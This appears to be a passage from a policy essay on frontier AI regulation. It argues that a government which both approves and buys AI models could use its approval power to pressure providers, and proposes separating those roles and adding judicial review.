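Stronger regulation might make these limits easier to enforce against companies but harder to enforce against governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and powers to control the pace of development. The government would be able to block risky training. A company might also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

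There is a good case for such powers if a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. But the state that decides whether a provider may proceed would also be one of its customers. Suppose a provider expects a new model to earn $1 billion a month, and the Pentagon asks it to drop its surveillance ban while a regulator is reviewing the model. A three-month delay would cost the provider $3 billion in sales, 15 times the maximum value of Anthropic's agreement with the department. Nobody would need to make a threat, because the provider's executives would know that the Pentagon and the regulator answered to the same president.

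The administration has already partly mixed these roles. In June, The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) observed that the White House had not hesitated to take a regulatory approach to Anthropic, despite its commitment to deregulation. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The signatories objected to a confidential process in which the federal government gets priority access. If the terms of that access stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are testing a model for danger, trying it out as a customer, or both.

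Such rules could also favour large companies, which can afford audits and waiting periods more easily than new competitors can. That advantage would not protect large companies from pressure, because a regulator could still use its power of approval to get better terms for the military.

Separating the job of regulating AI from the job of buying it would help. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines and the Department of Veterans Affairs buys many of them, and a dispute over a drug's price is not supposed to affect its approval. An AI regulator could likewise stay outside the departments that buy models. But formal separation gave Anthropic little protection in February 2026, when the president told civilian agencies that had no dispute with the company to drop Claude, and they did so within days.

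The law creating the power would therefore need to restrict how officials use it. Congress could list the dangers that justify blocking a model, such as serious help with biological weapons, and forbid the regulator from considering a company's contract terms or public statements. The regulator would have to give written reasons by a fixed date, or the company could go ahead. A company could appeal to a court that could see the test results, including classified ones. Officials who wanted to punish a provider would still say its model was dangerous, but they would have to show a judge which test it failed and whether they had let a more cooperative rival pass with the same score.
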